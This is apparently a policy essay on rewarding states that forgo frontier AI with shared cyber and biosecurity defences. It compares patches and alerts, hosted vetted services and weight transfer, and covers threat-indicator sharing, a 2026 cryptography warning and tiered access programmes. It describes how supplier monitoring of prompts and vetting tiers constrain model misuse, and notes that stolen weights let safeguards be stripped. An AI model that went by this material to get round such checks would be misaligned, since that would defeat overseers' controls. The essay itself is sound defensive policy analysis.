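# Sharing AI cyber and biosecurity defences with states that forgo frontier AI: outputs, hosted services or models

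## The offer, the recipients and the three ways to deliver it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. These models can search software for flaws and write repairs, but can also write the code an attacker needs to break in. In June 2026, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the technology was about to strengthen offensive hacking, as Reuters reported in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026).

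Researchers have drafted agreements under which states would promise not to develop AI beyond some limit. A state that kept this promise would still face attacks made with the frontier AI of others, and it would have given up one way of building its own defences. This has led to the idea of an exchange, in which a state that promises to forgo frontier AI (the restraining state) receives protection from a state or company that has it (the supplier).

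### An exchange that no treaty contains

No treaty contains this exchange. It is a proposal, and its pieces come from older proposals that ask for different things.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, contains the strictest form of the promise to forgo frontier AI. Its first article bars every party from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and from permitting work that materially advances toward it. In a 2026 publication under the same title, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their treaty would bind all parties equally, whereas a supplier that offers defences in return for the promise would keep its own frontier AI.

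The idea of rewarding states for restraint has a separate history. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members, and keep the most dangerous models, and the chips behind them, away from states outside the pact. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulating frontier AI, not for forgoing it. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, find an exchange of this sort worth considering but take no position on it. They also think it premature to formalise a divide between "haves" and "have nots", which such an exchange would do.

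*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), comes closer to the exchange. It suggests that states with frontier AI could commit to sharing benefits so that other states do not pursue risky development of their own. If the commitment is credible, a recipient may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the benefits than by entering a race it will probably lose. The report adds that such arrangements will likely need mechanisms to hold the giver to its commitment. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, goes further and predicts that no binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain. That may be an overstatement, since a state could also sign out of fear of what AI might do.

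Defensive help could also affect how long the restraint lasts. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses conditions under which signatories might loosen the limits. One possible condition is progress in "preparedness", which includes society's resilience to stronger cyberattacks. Under that condition, protecting the restraining states would bring the end of the restrictions closer.

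### What the restraining state gives up

Most states would give up little today by promising not to develop frontier AI. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, and concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier AI on their own. They face a choice between "dependency and weakness". They can adopt foreign systems and accept that the supplier may withhold or exploit them, or they can do without.

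Some of these states have considerable power in other respects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market or regulation gives it some influence over how others deploy their models. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less computing power than the frontier requires. Promising to forgo frontier AI would close off an industrial option that both countries still have. Australia might give up that option willingly. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* recommends seeking priority access to the strongest models, or a tiered system that opens them to security agencies and vetted organisations.

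A supplier may have reason to offer defences even to a state that cannot currently build frontier AI. The state may become able to do so later. Finke notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI even under a cap on computing power. Protecting the state also helps protect the supplier, because attacks can spread across borders. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the malicious program that spread to more than 200,000 computer systems in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England, apparently by accident.

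The restraining state may ask why it needs a treaty when it could buy a subscription. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously, because deliberate sharing is redundant if the market spreads AI's benefits quickly and widely. The market often does so for ordinary AI products, but it did not for the strongest cyber models in the first half of 2026. Anthropic, an American AI company, restricted its Mythos model to selected partners under Project Glasswing, and Chatham House observed that most of the world's governments and central banks had no access.

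### Where defensive help fits among the benefits of AI

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three kinds, according to what is shared. The first is sharing resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods. The second is sharing access to finished AI systems, through an application, through an API (a connection that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model) or by letting others download the model. The third is sharing the financial proceeds, such as part of a company's profits.

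They separately sort the motives into three groups. The first is speeding up growth in poorer countries with AI. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it chooses. The third is geopolitical, and includes winning adherence to safety standards, easing a race, strengthening partnerships and improving collective security, which covers defensive cyber tools and systems that detect pandemics. In a shorter piece under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis judge that sharing defensive applications probably carries fewer risks than some other forms of benefit sharing. Whether that holds depends a good deal on how the supplier delivers them.

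A supplier can share these defences in three ways. Output sharing gives the recipient finished protections made with AI, but no access to the AI itself. A hosted service lets the recipient use the AI over a network while the supplier keeps the model and the computers. Model transfer gives the recipient the model to run. Hosted services and model transfer both count as access in GovAI's scheme. Output sharing is harder to classify, since a repaired program is a product of the AI rather than a way to use it. The best parallel in the GovAI report is from outside AI. The United States shares surveillance data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China, so that they can receive warnings of satellite collisions without needing the radars.

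*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) sets different boundaries for benefit sharing than GovAI does. It makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of the three pillars of benefit sharing, alongside redistribution and technology transfer. On that view, even a generous gift fails as benefit sharing if it spreads the means of attack.

Some writers also distinguish benefit sharing from power sharing. Power sharing gives the recipient a capability or a say in decisions that it can use independently of the giver, which shifts the balance of power between them. Benefit sharing leaves that balance roughly unchanged. The line is blurry, since a large enough sum of money, given irrevocably, is also power. The distinction still matters to this exchange, because a state that gives up a whole line of technology may not accept compensation that the other side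 can cut off. A repaired program is plainly a benefit, while a frontier model on the recipient's own computers comes close to power. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats "benefit-sharing and diffusion of power" as a single advantage of models that anyone can download. A hosted service falls somewhere between, depending on how closely the supplier monitors its use and how easily the supplier can end it.

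### One flaw in a water utility

Suppose a city's water utility controls its pumps and chlorine dosing with a program from a foreign manufacturer. An AI model examines the program and finds that it never checks the length of the messages it accepts over the network, so an overlong message can make it run the sender's commands. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system, such as a message written to trigger this flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, here perhaps a few lines that reject overlong messages. A signature is a rule that security software uses to recognise an attack. With a signature for the malicious message, security software can block it during the weeks before the utility can install the patch.

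With output sharing, the supplier runs the model on its own copy of the control program, probably together with the manufacturer, and sends out the patch and the signature. It may add an alert with indicators, which are signs of an attack such as the network addresses that attackers have used. The utility needs to know which of its pumping stations run the affected version. It also needs a spare controller on which to test the patch, an engineer to install it, and an hour in which staff can work the pumps by hand. Nobody at the utility needs to know about AI. But the supplier decides which software to examine, in what order, and whom to tell and when. If the utility also relies on a program that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago, it will get no patch for that program unless the supplier obtains a copy and chooses to examine it.

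With a hosted service, the utility or the national cyber agency gets a login. Its analysts choose what to examine, upload the control program and the contractor's old program, and receive a list of suspected flaws with draft repairs. They also have to tell real flaws from false alarms, test the repairs and install them, and they need a reliable connection. A less obvious drawback is that the supplier can see the code that runs the city's water and learns of its weaknesses as soon as its owner does. The supplier keeps the model, decides which version the recipient may use and which requests the model refuses, and can close the account. *Structured access* (2022) gives the reasoning for this arrangement. A cloud user has no local copy of the software and so cannot strip out its safety features.

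Model transfer removes that protection. The recipient gets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. The cyber agency can now scan the water utility's software without any of it leaving the country, retrain the model on local equipment, and keep using it if relations with the supplier break down. The recipient must provide the AI chips, the electricity, the engineers, and security good enough to keep foreign intelligence services from copying the weights. The supplier keeps almost no control over the recipient's copy, but it does control the next model. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If so, a frontier model that is never updated will lose its lead over China's models in about that time.

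An option between hosted services and model transfer may one day be possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes special computing devices that would enforce rules on the AI they run. A supplier could place a model on another state's devices, where the state could use it in full privacy and the supplier could not take it back, while the hardware kept the sharing secure. This would give the recipient much of the independence of model transfer and keep some of the protection of a hosted service, provided that the devices could withstand a government's attempts to open them.

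### An alert, a screening service and a biological model

The three methods also apply to biology, but there the recipient has more to do before anyone is protected. Under output sharing, the supplier's AI might detect an unusual pathogen in public health data and send the restraining state an alert, perhaps with the pathogen's genetic sequence and a design for a test. A software patch removes the flaw it addresses, but a state that receives an alert still needs laboratories to make the test, clinics to use it, and some way of treating or isolating the sick. The supplier decides how early to send the alert and how much to include.

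A hosted service could screen orders sent to companies that make DNA, because a customer could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus from them. A company in the restraining state would send each order to the service, which would advise it to ship the order or hold it for a closer look. These orders may contain customers' trade secrets, and someone must follow up the suspicious ones. The service's supplier controls the list of worrying sequences and how orders are compared with it.

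Under model transfer, a national laboratory would run a biological model itself, such as one that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine. It would need biologists who could test the predictions in the laboratory, and the supplier could not prevent anyone with the weights from using the model to choose mutations to add to a virus. Zelikow and colleagues point out that vaccine designers already depend on scientists who work with, and sometimes develop, dangerous pathogens in costly high-security laboratories.

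Biology also gives reason for caution about exchanges in general. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that poorer countries have provided genetic resources for research in richer ones but, despite several international agreements, have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products.

### Four questions for each method

The first question about each method is how much offensive spillover it causes, meaning the help attackers get when something meant for defence is shared. A patch for the water utility's program shows a careful reader where the flaw was, and a login to the scanning service is useful to attackers as well as to the system's owner. Sharing weights is more dangerous. Zelikow and colleagues consider it already obvious that bad actors will strip the safeguards from any model whose weights they hold. OpenAI's *Democratic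 governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may favour defenders over attackers. If OpenAI is right, delay is also risky, so a supplier cannot eliminate the risk by sharing nothing.

The second question is whether a state that forgoes frontier AI can decide for itself what to defend, do so without revealing its weaknesses to the supplier, and build its own skills in the process. Wiaterek and Snoeij suspect that "sharing" may simply mirror dependency. For O'Keefe, the supplier's difficulty is that benefits must empower the recipient without allowing it to break the agreement and take the model weights.

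The remaining two questions, control of updates and the power of cutoff, are easy to confuse. Control of updates concerns who decides when a defence changes and whether the recipient may test or refuse the change. A supplier that never threatens to leave can still send a patch that stops the pumps, or send a good one a month late. Cutoff is the ending of access or updates by the supplier or its government. This happened in June 2026, when an American export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every user, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts. The effect of a cutoff depends on what the recipient has left. The utility keeps the patches it has installed and the cyber agency keeps any weights it holds, but a login to a closed service becomes useless. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave a country more vulnerable than if it had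 never planned on the help.

### A strong agency and a small response team

The answers depend on the recipient. NATO's communications and information agency is among the most capable customers a supplier could have. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has put as many as 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) through the company's models in a month. A rich state with a strong cyber agency can use any of the three methods and bargain over them. Chatham House advises states that align with an AI power to get access guarantees and the conditions for suspension in writing, and to keep enough technical skill at home to monitor what they receive.

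A poor state may have a response team of half a dozen people to cover every ministry, bank and waterworks in the country. A login to a hosted service, which NATO uses heavily, would help such a team less. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes of the American programmes that access to an advanced model does not guarantee better defence. That applies even more to a team with nobody free to read the results than to security companies in the United States. A state that received the model itself would need still more chips, electricity and specialists. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and that about one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, so money for the computers would not by itself produce the staff.

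Finished protections require the least from such a team, but it still needs advice on which ones to prioritise. For example, two hundred patches might arrive in a week when the team can help install only ten.

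## The case for sharing only patches, detection signatures and alerts

Output sharing appeals to a state with few specialists mainly because patches arrive ready to install. The supplier's model has already searched the code, engineers have separated the real flaws from the false alarms, and the manufacturer has tested the repair. A response team of six can install the patch on the day it arrives.

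The supplier has its own reasons to prefer this method, because the model stays on its computers. The recipient cannot turn the model against a third country, and there are no weights in the recipient's data centre for a spy to copy. The supplier can therefore help states that it would never trust with an account to use the model, much as the United States sends satellite collision warnings to China. Attackers may still learn something from a patch, but they do not get the system that found the flaw.

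A delivered fix also keeps working if relations with the supplying state break down, although the recipient will then get no fixes for later flaws. Delivery needs little new infrastructure. Manufacturers already send patches through automatic updates, and security teams have exchanged threat indicators through shared servers for more than a decade. A company that screens DNA orders could receive corrections to its screening software in a similar way.

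A supplier cannot, however, reward restraint with patches for widely used software, because every customer gets them, including customers in states that have promised nothing. It could instead reserve earlier warnings, repairs to software that only restraining states use, and help with installation for those states. Help with installation may matter more than it sounds, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026), told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that will address decades of "technical debt", the flaws that build up when owners put off maintenance.

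### From a detected attack to a blocked one

Alerts are easier to direct at chosen recipients than patches. Suppose attackers first exploit the water utility's flaw in another country. An AI model that scans network records there detects an unknown machine sending overlong messages to pump controllers. An analyst confirms the attack and extracts three indicators: the machine's network address, the fingerprint of a malicious program it left behind, and the format of the messages. The analyst then writes a signature based on the message format.

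The analyst's software then puts the findings into STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that other security software can read. Each finding becomes an object with labelled fields for the pattern to look for, the time from which it is valid, an optional expiry date and the sender's confidence in it. The pattern for the network address might be `[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7']`. Other objects can link the address to the malicious program and the program to the flaw.

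The sender also attaches a handling label, usually from the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits an alert to the individuals who receive it. Amber lets recipients share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green lets them share it within their wider community, and clear sets no limit. These labels depend on trust, since no software can stop a person who has read a red alert from repeating it.

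The sender can transmit the alert using TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Indicator Information), a set of rules for moving STIX objects over an encrypted web connection. The sender places the objects in a collection on a server, and the recipient's computer downloads new ones at regular intervals. The sender can also use MISP, a free program that began as the Malware Information Sharing Platform. Each organisation runs its own MISP server, and the servers copy alerts to one another.

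The recipient's software turns the objects into rules. A firewall blocks the address, antivirus software looks for the fingerprint, and a system that inspects network traffic applies the signature. Before blocking an address, a careful team checks it against a list of harmless ones, because blocking one that belongs to a large cloud provider could cut a hospital off from its records. The team also searches old logs for earlier activity by the attackers. All this can take minutes if the utility has equipment that accepts such rules and somebody has connected it.

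Many indicators go out of date within days. An attacker can rent a new network address in minutes, and changing one byte of a malicious program gives it a new fingerprint. An attacker with a capable AI model could do both for every victim. Expiry dates in STIX help recipients clear out old entries but do not restore the lost protection. Signatures that capture how an attack works last longer, because whoever attacks the water utility can change address but still has to send an overlong message. A patch lasts longest because it removes the flaw. A supplier that meant to protect its recipients would therefore put most of its effort into patches and these longer-lasting signatures, and would send addresses mainly to help recipients find out whether they had already been attacked.

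### A government hub and a federated network

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, runs the central server for the American government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS). Participants send it indicators in the STIX format, and the agency removes personal information, withholds the sender's name on request, and distributes them to all participants. A recipient needs only one connection and one agreement. Security Magazine, summarising an older audit, lists "foreign government companies" among those with whom the department had developed the means to share, so its channels could extend beyond the United States.

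MISP has no central hub. The organisation that creates an alert decides how far it may spread: to its own staff, to users of the same server, to directly connected servers, to every connected server, or to a named group. A restraining state could run its own server, accept alerts from several suppliers and neighbours, and keep the alerts it had already received if one of them disconnected. This takes more work than joining a hub, where the operator can maintain the server, remove duplicates and judge which senders are reliable once for everyone. Restraining states could share that work, and Chatham House concludes from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together.

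Participation in the hub grew in 2019 and 2020 and the volume of shared information jumped, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024). But the department's Inspector General, its internal auditor, found the information "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, as The Record reported from a later audit. The auditors attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The volume fell mostly because one important federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns.

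These figures describe a voluntary scheme, in which a participant may take indicators without contributing any. A supplier with frontier AI would have more to send, and under a treaty it would have to send it, so the fall in participation is weak evidence against output sharing. The departure of that one agency is more worrying, because a restraining state might have only one important source. A federated network would not help much if one member supplied most of the useful alerts. The complaint about quality also applies, since a small team gains nothing from alerts that lack instructions for responding.

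### A law that keeps expiring

American companies share threat data under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some of the legal risks. The law lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Congress has since passed several short extensions and let the law lapse again. The extension passed in September 2026 expires on 11 December. On 8 December the House of Representatives introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again while funding the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

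Hardly anyone in the dispute over renewing the US cyber threat-sharing law objects to sharing indicators as such. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years. Banks, utilities and other industries want the law's protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has been the obstacle because he insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

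A restraining state would be exposed to quarrels of this kind. If the law lapsed, American companies might share less with their own government, which would then have less to pass on, even though nobody in Washington had decided to punish the recipient. The future of the sharing hub, AIS, is also uncertain. In *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the Inspector General found that CISA had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for running AIS after the law expired. A treaty that promised alerts would need a domestic law that stayed in force for at least as long as the promise.

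### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The imagined alert about the water utility identifies the attack precisely, but when the American government issued a real warning in December 2026 about discoveries made with frontier AI, it left out almost all the detail.

On 2 December America's National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with two other American bodies, it added that these discoveries did not amount to an immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

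Three days later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a little more in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They had promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

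Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He referred questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. Some companies were briefed too. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirming that it had been briefed and that he could not yet give all the details.

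A good argument for this secrecy is that replacing the encryption in a country's banks, ministries and power stations takes years, whereas a manufacturer can often repair an ordinary program in days. Naming the algorithm would have shown every hostile government where to look while nearly all the vulnerable systems were still running. The companies also believed that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and a public warning without the method gives them at least some of that time.

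### What a state outside the circle could do

A government with no briefing could still do much to adopt post-quantum encryption, because the standards are public and neither the United States nor an AI company can take them back. Much of the protection would reach its citizens without government action. Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic already under post-quantum encryption at about 70%, and expected people whose devices update automatically to get the improvement that way. The government could list the systems that use older methods, require the new ones in its contracts, and follow the advice in NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) to keep pace with faster changes in cryptography. Agility means building systems so that their owners can replace an encryption method without rebuilding the rest.

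The government would have much more trouble deciding what to do first. For systems that cannot yet move, the NSA's guidance suggests using larger versions of established methods as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Most of the web relies on two families of encryption, RSA and elliptic curves. Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using either family was at risk. An outsider cannot tell whether Prince knew of a danger to the larger keys or was just being cautious.

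*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects specialists' attempts to work out what had been withheld. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list of methods in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than the public does. A state with one good cryptographer could have followed the same clues, but so could an attacker, which reduces the value of withholding the name.

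The timetables were no clearer. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain, which had the classified briefing, kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. A poor state that copied the companies might spend its whole security budget on encryption and leave ordinary flaws unfixed. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can take down important systems. If the state copied Britain, it would be trusting a judgement without seeing the reasons for it.

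The public warning therefore gave outsiders a remedy but no way to judge how urgently they needed it. A treaty could narrow this gap by promising states that forgo frontier AI the briefing that Britain received. That promise would be hard to keep for a large and varied membership, because classified channels require vetted officials, secure equipment and long-standing trust, and each additional recipient could leak the secret. A supplier might instead tell a few officials in each state which systems to move first, without explaining why.

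### Flaws that the supplier keeps to itself

There was at least a warning in December, but a supplier might stay silent if a flaw matters little to its own economy, if an ally sells the faulty product, or if its spies want to use the flaw. US officials use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to weigh the benefit of repairing a flaw against the intelligence they could gain by keeping it secret. Soghoian considers the process biased. In the cryptography case, Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

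The US government may be tightening its hold on such findings. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for AI research on cryptography and give the agency a first look at the results, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI down and disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of whether their own infrastructure is secure, according to Clark and Roussi (2026) in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus*. A restraining state would be less able to check for itself than these US allies, which have strong agencies of their own, because it would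 have given up the kind of AI that made the discovery.

One remedy is a treaty that requires the supplier state to tell recipients about any serious flaw in software they use within a fixed number of days of learning about it, with a longer delay allowed only while the manufacturer prepares a repair. The duty would have to bind the state as well as the company. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted their government on the timing of disclosure, and a government could order a company to stay silent even if it had promised a foreign customer prompt notice.

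Existing commitments do not clearly cover flaws that AI models find before attackers do. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, so it would not cover a flaw that nobody has yet used. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. It includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but a weakness that a company discovers in its own tests may not count as one. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States and China did not sign and that the Call sets no deadlines.

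Any such duty is hard to enforce, because a recipient cannot easily prove that a supplier knew about a flaw and kept quiet. Independent discovery provides a partial check. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, and their joint statement stressed that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. A government that hoards a flaw therefore risks a rival finding it and using it against the government's own networks. This risk gives the supplier a selfish reason to disclose flaws in software it uses itself, but not in software used only in the recipient's country.

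### Software that only the recipient uses

That software, such as the local contractor's old program at the water utility, is the largest gap in output sharing. Tax systems, hospital records and election registers often run on such programs. An attacker who steals a copy can use frontier AI to search it for flaws as easily as they could search a commercial product.

Scanning on request would fill part of the gap. The restraining state would send the program to the supplier, whose staff would run the model on it and return a patch with testing instructions, so the state would never have access to the AI itself. The supplier would have to check that the state was responsible for the software, because a request to scan another country's power-grid controls could be an attempt to find a way to break into them. The restraining state would have to reveal the code and its weaknesses to a foreign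 power, as it would with a hosted service.

The recipient would also need some control over when its requests were handled. A treaty could grant each state a yearly allowance of the supplier's computing time, to use on whatever software it chose, so that the supplier could not put its own requests first indefinitely. A small response team might never use up its allowance, but a capable agency would soon want more than finished patches. It would want to ask why the model rated a flaw as serious, scan the program again after every change, and try several repairs on its own equipment. If these requests had to go through the supplier's staff, each step could take days, whereas an analyst with direct access to the model could do it in an afternoon.

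## The case for a hosted service open to vetted defenders

With a hosted service, the agency's analysts do this work themselves and set their own priorities. They can put the election register ahead of the tax system without anyone abroad having to agree. Because the supplier keeps the weights, it can also watch for misuse. If someone using a health ministry's account starts asking about a neighbouring country's power grid, the supplier can investigate and close the account.

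The recipient also gets each new model without installing anything. Vetted users of Anthropic's restricted Mythos line began with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had Mythos 5.2 by November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that this version scored 89.6% on a test called CVE Rediscovery, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A state running its own copy of 5.1 would have missed the improvement.

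### How tiered access works

The main difficulty is that attackers and defenders make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to break into it. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop many owners. Tiered access avoids this problem by giving the public a model with strict filters and giving a less restricted one to people whose identity and purpose the supplier has checked.

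Suppose an analyst at the national cyber agency asks the public model to review the water utility's control program, and the model reports the missing length check. Before the utility stops a pump to install a patch, the analyst wants proof that the flaw is real, so she asks for a message that would trigger it. That message is an exploit, so an automated filter may block the request. If it does, the agency has to apply for vetted access to continue.

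Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires the agency to give its legal name, address and registration number, verify the identity of the person applying, and describe its security work. The agency must also attest that it takes measures such as using multi-factor login and replacing access keys often, because a thief who took over an approved account would gain its permissions. The programme has had three tiers since October.

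| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

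The analyst probably needs only Defense Access. Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion and election interference, among other things.

Anthropic normally stores Mythos users' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published by Anthropic, explains that a sophisticated attacker can spread a job over many sessions and accounts, and each request may look harmless. The monitoring software can connect the requests only if they have been stored.

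A supplier that detects misuse can respond without closing the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists stricter blocking, smaller quotas, a new identity check and a move to a lower tier. Anthropic's terms let the company narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Anthropic's approval by default covers only work on the approved organisation's own code and systems, which would be awkward for a national agency. An agency that scanned the water utility's program on the utility's behalf would probably need separate approval, and the utility could then receive only finished results that agency staff had reviewed. OpenAI lets approved users examine any system they have explicit permission to test, but forbids them to pass the access on. An agreement between states would have to explicitly authorise the agency to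 work for every ministry and utility in the country.

### Project Glasswing and its results

The best evidence that such a service helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore withheld the model from the public and let these defenders use it first, with up to $100 million in usage credits. After using the credits, they were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, so the price has fallen by about two-thirds in seven months.

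By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker model. Both were examining their own code, as a restraining state would want to examine the code of its tax system.

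The update also shows how much human work remains. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. A small response team could therefore expect most such findings to be real, but would still have to work out which flaws to fix first.

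Repairs came much more slowly. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers, 75 had been patched by the time of the update. Many reports were only weeks old, so that figure understates how many flaws the maintainers eventually patched, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Owners who repaired their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A government that owns its old software is more like these customers than like an open-source volunteer, provided it still employs someone who understands the program.

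In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health services. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure a water utility in a country of five million would rank low, even if its government had promised to forgo frontier AI.

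Such a utility might be better served by a change Anthropic made in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security would run its scans on Mythos 5 and that security companies would build the model into their own products. The customer chooses the code to scan and gets back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access because a malicious user cannot steer the model. Like output sharing, it provides finished results, but it also lets the recipient choose what to examine. For a team of six, it may well be the most useful form of hosted service.

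In October Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started two months earlier and aimed to reach more users. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with $10 million in credits, and in April gave vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. In its plan that month, OpenAI argued that such systems should not be limited to a very small number of approved partners because attackers will not wait. It proposed instead to make vetting stricter for more capable or more permissive models.

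By June OpenAI was calling its cyber programme Daybreak, and in August it divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, offered a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the external filters that block security work. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained for tasks such as developing exploits.

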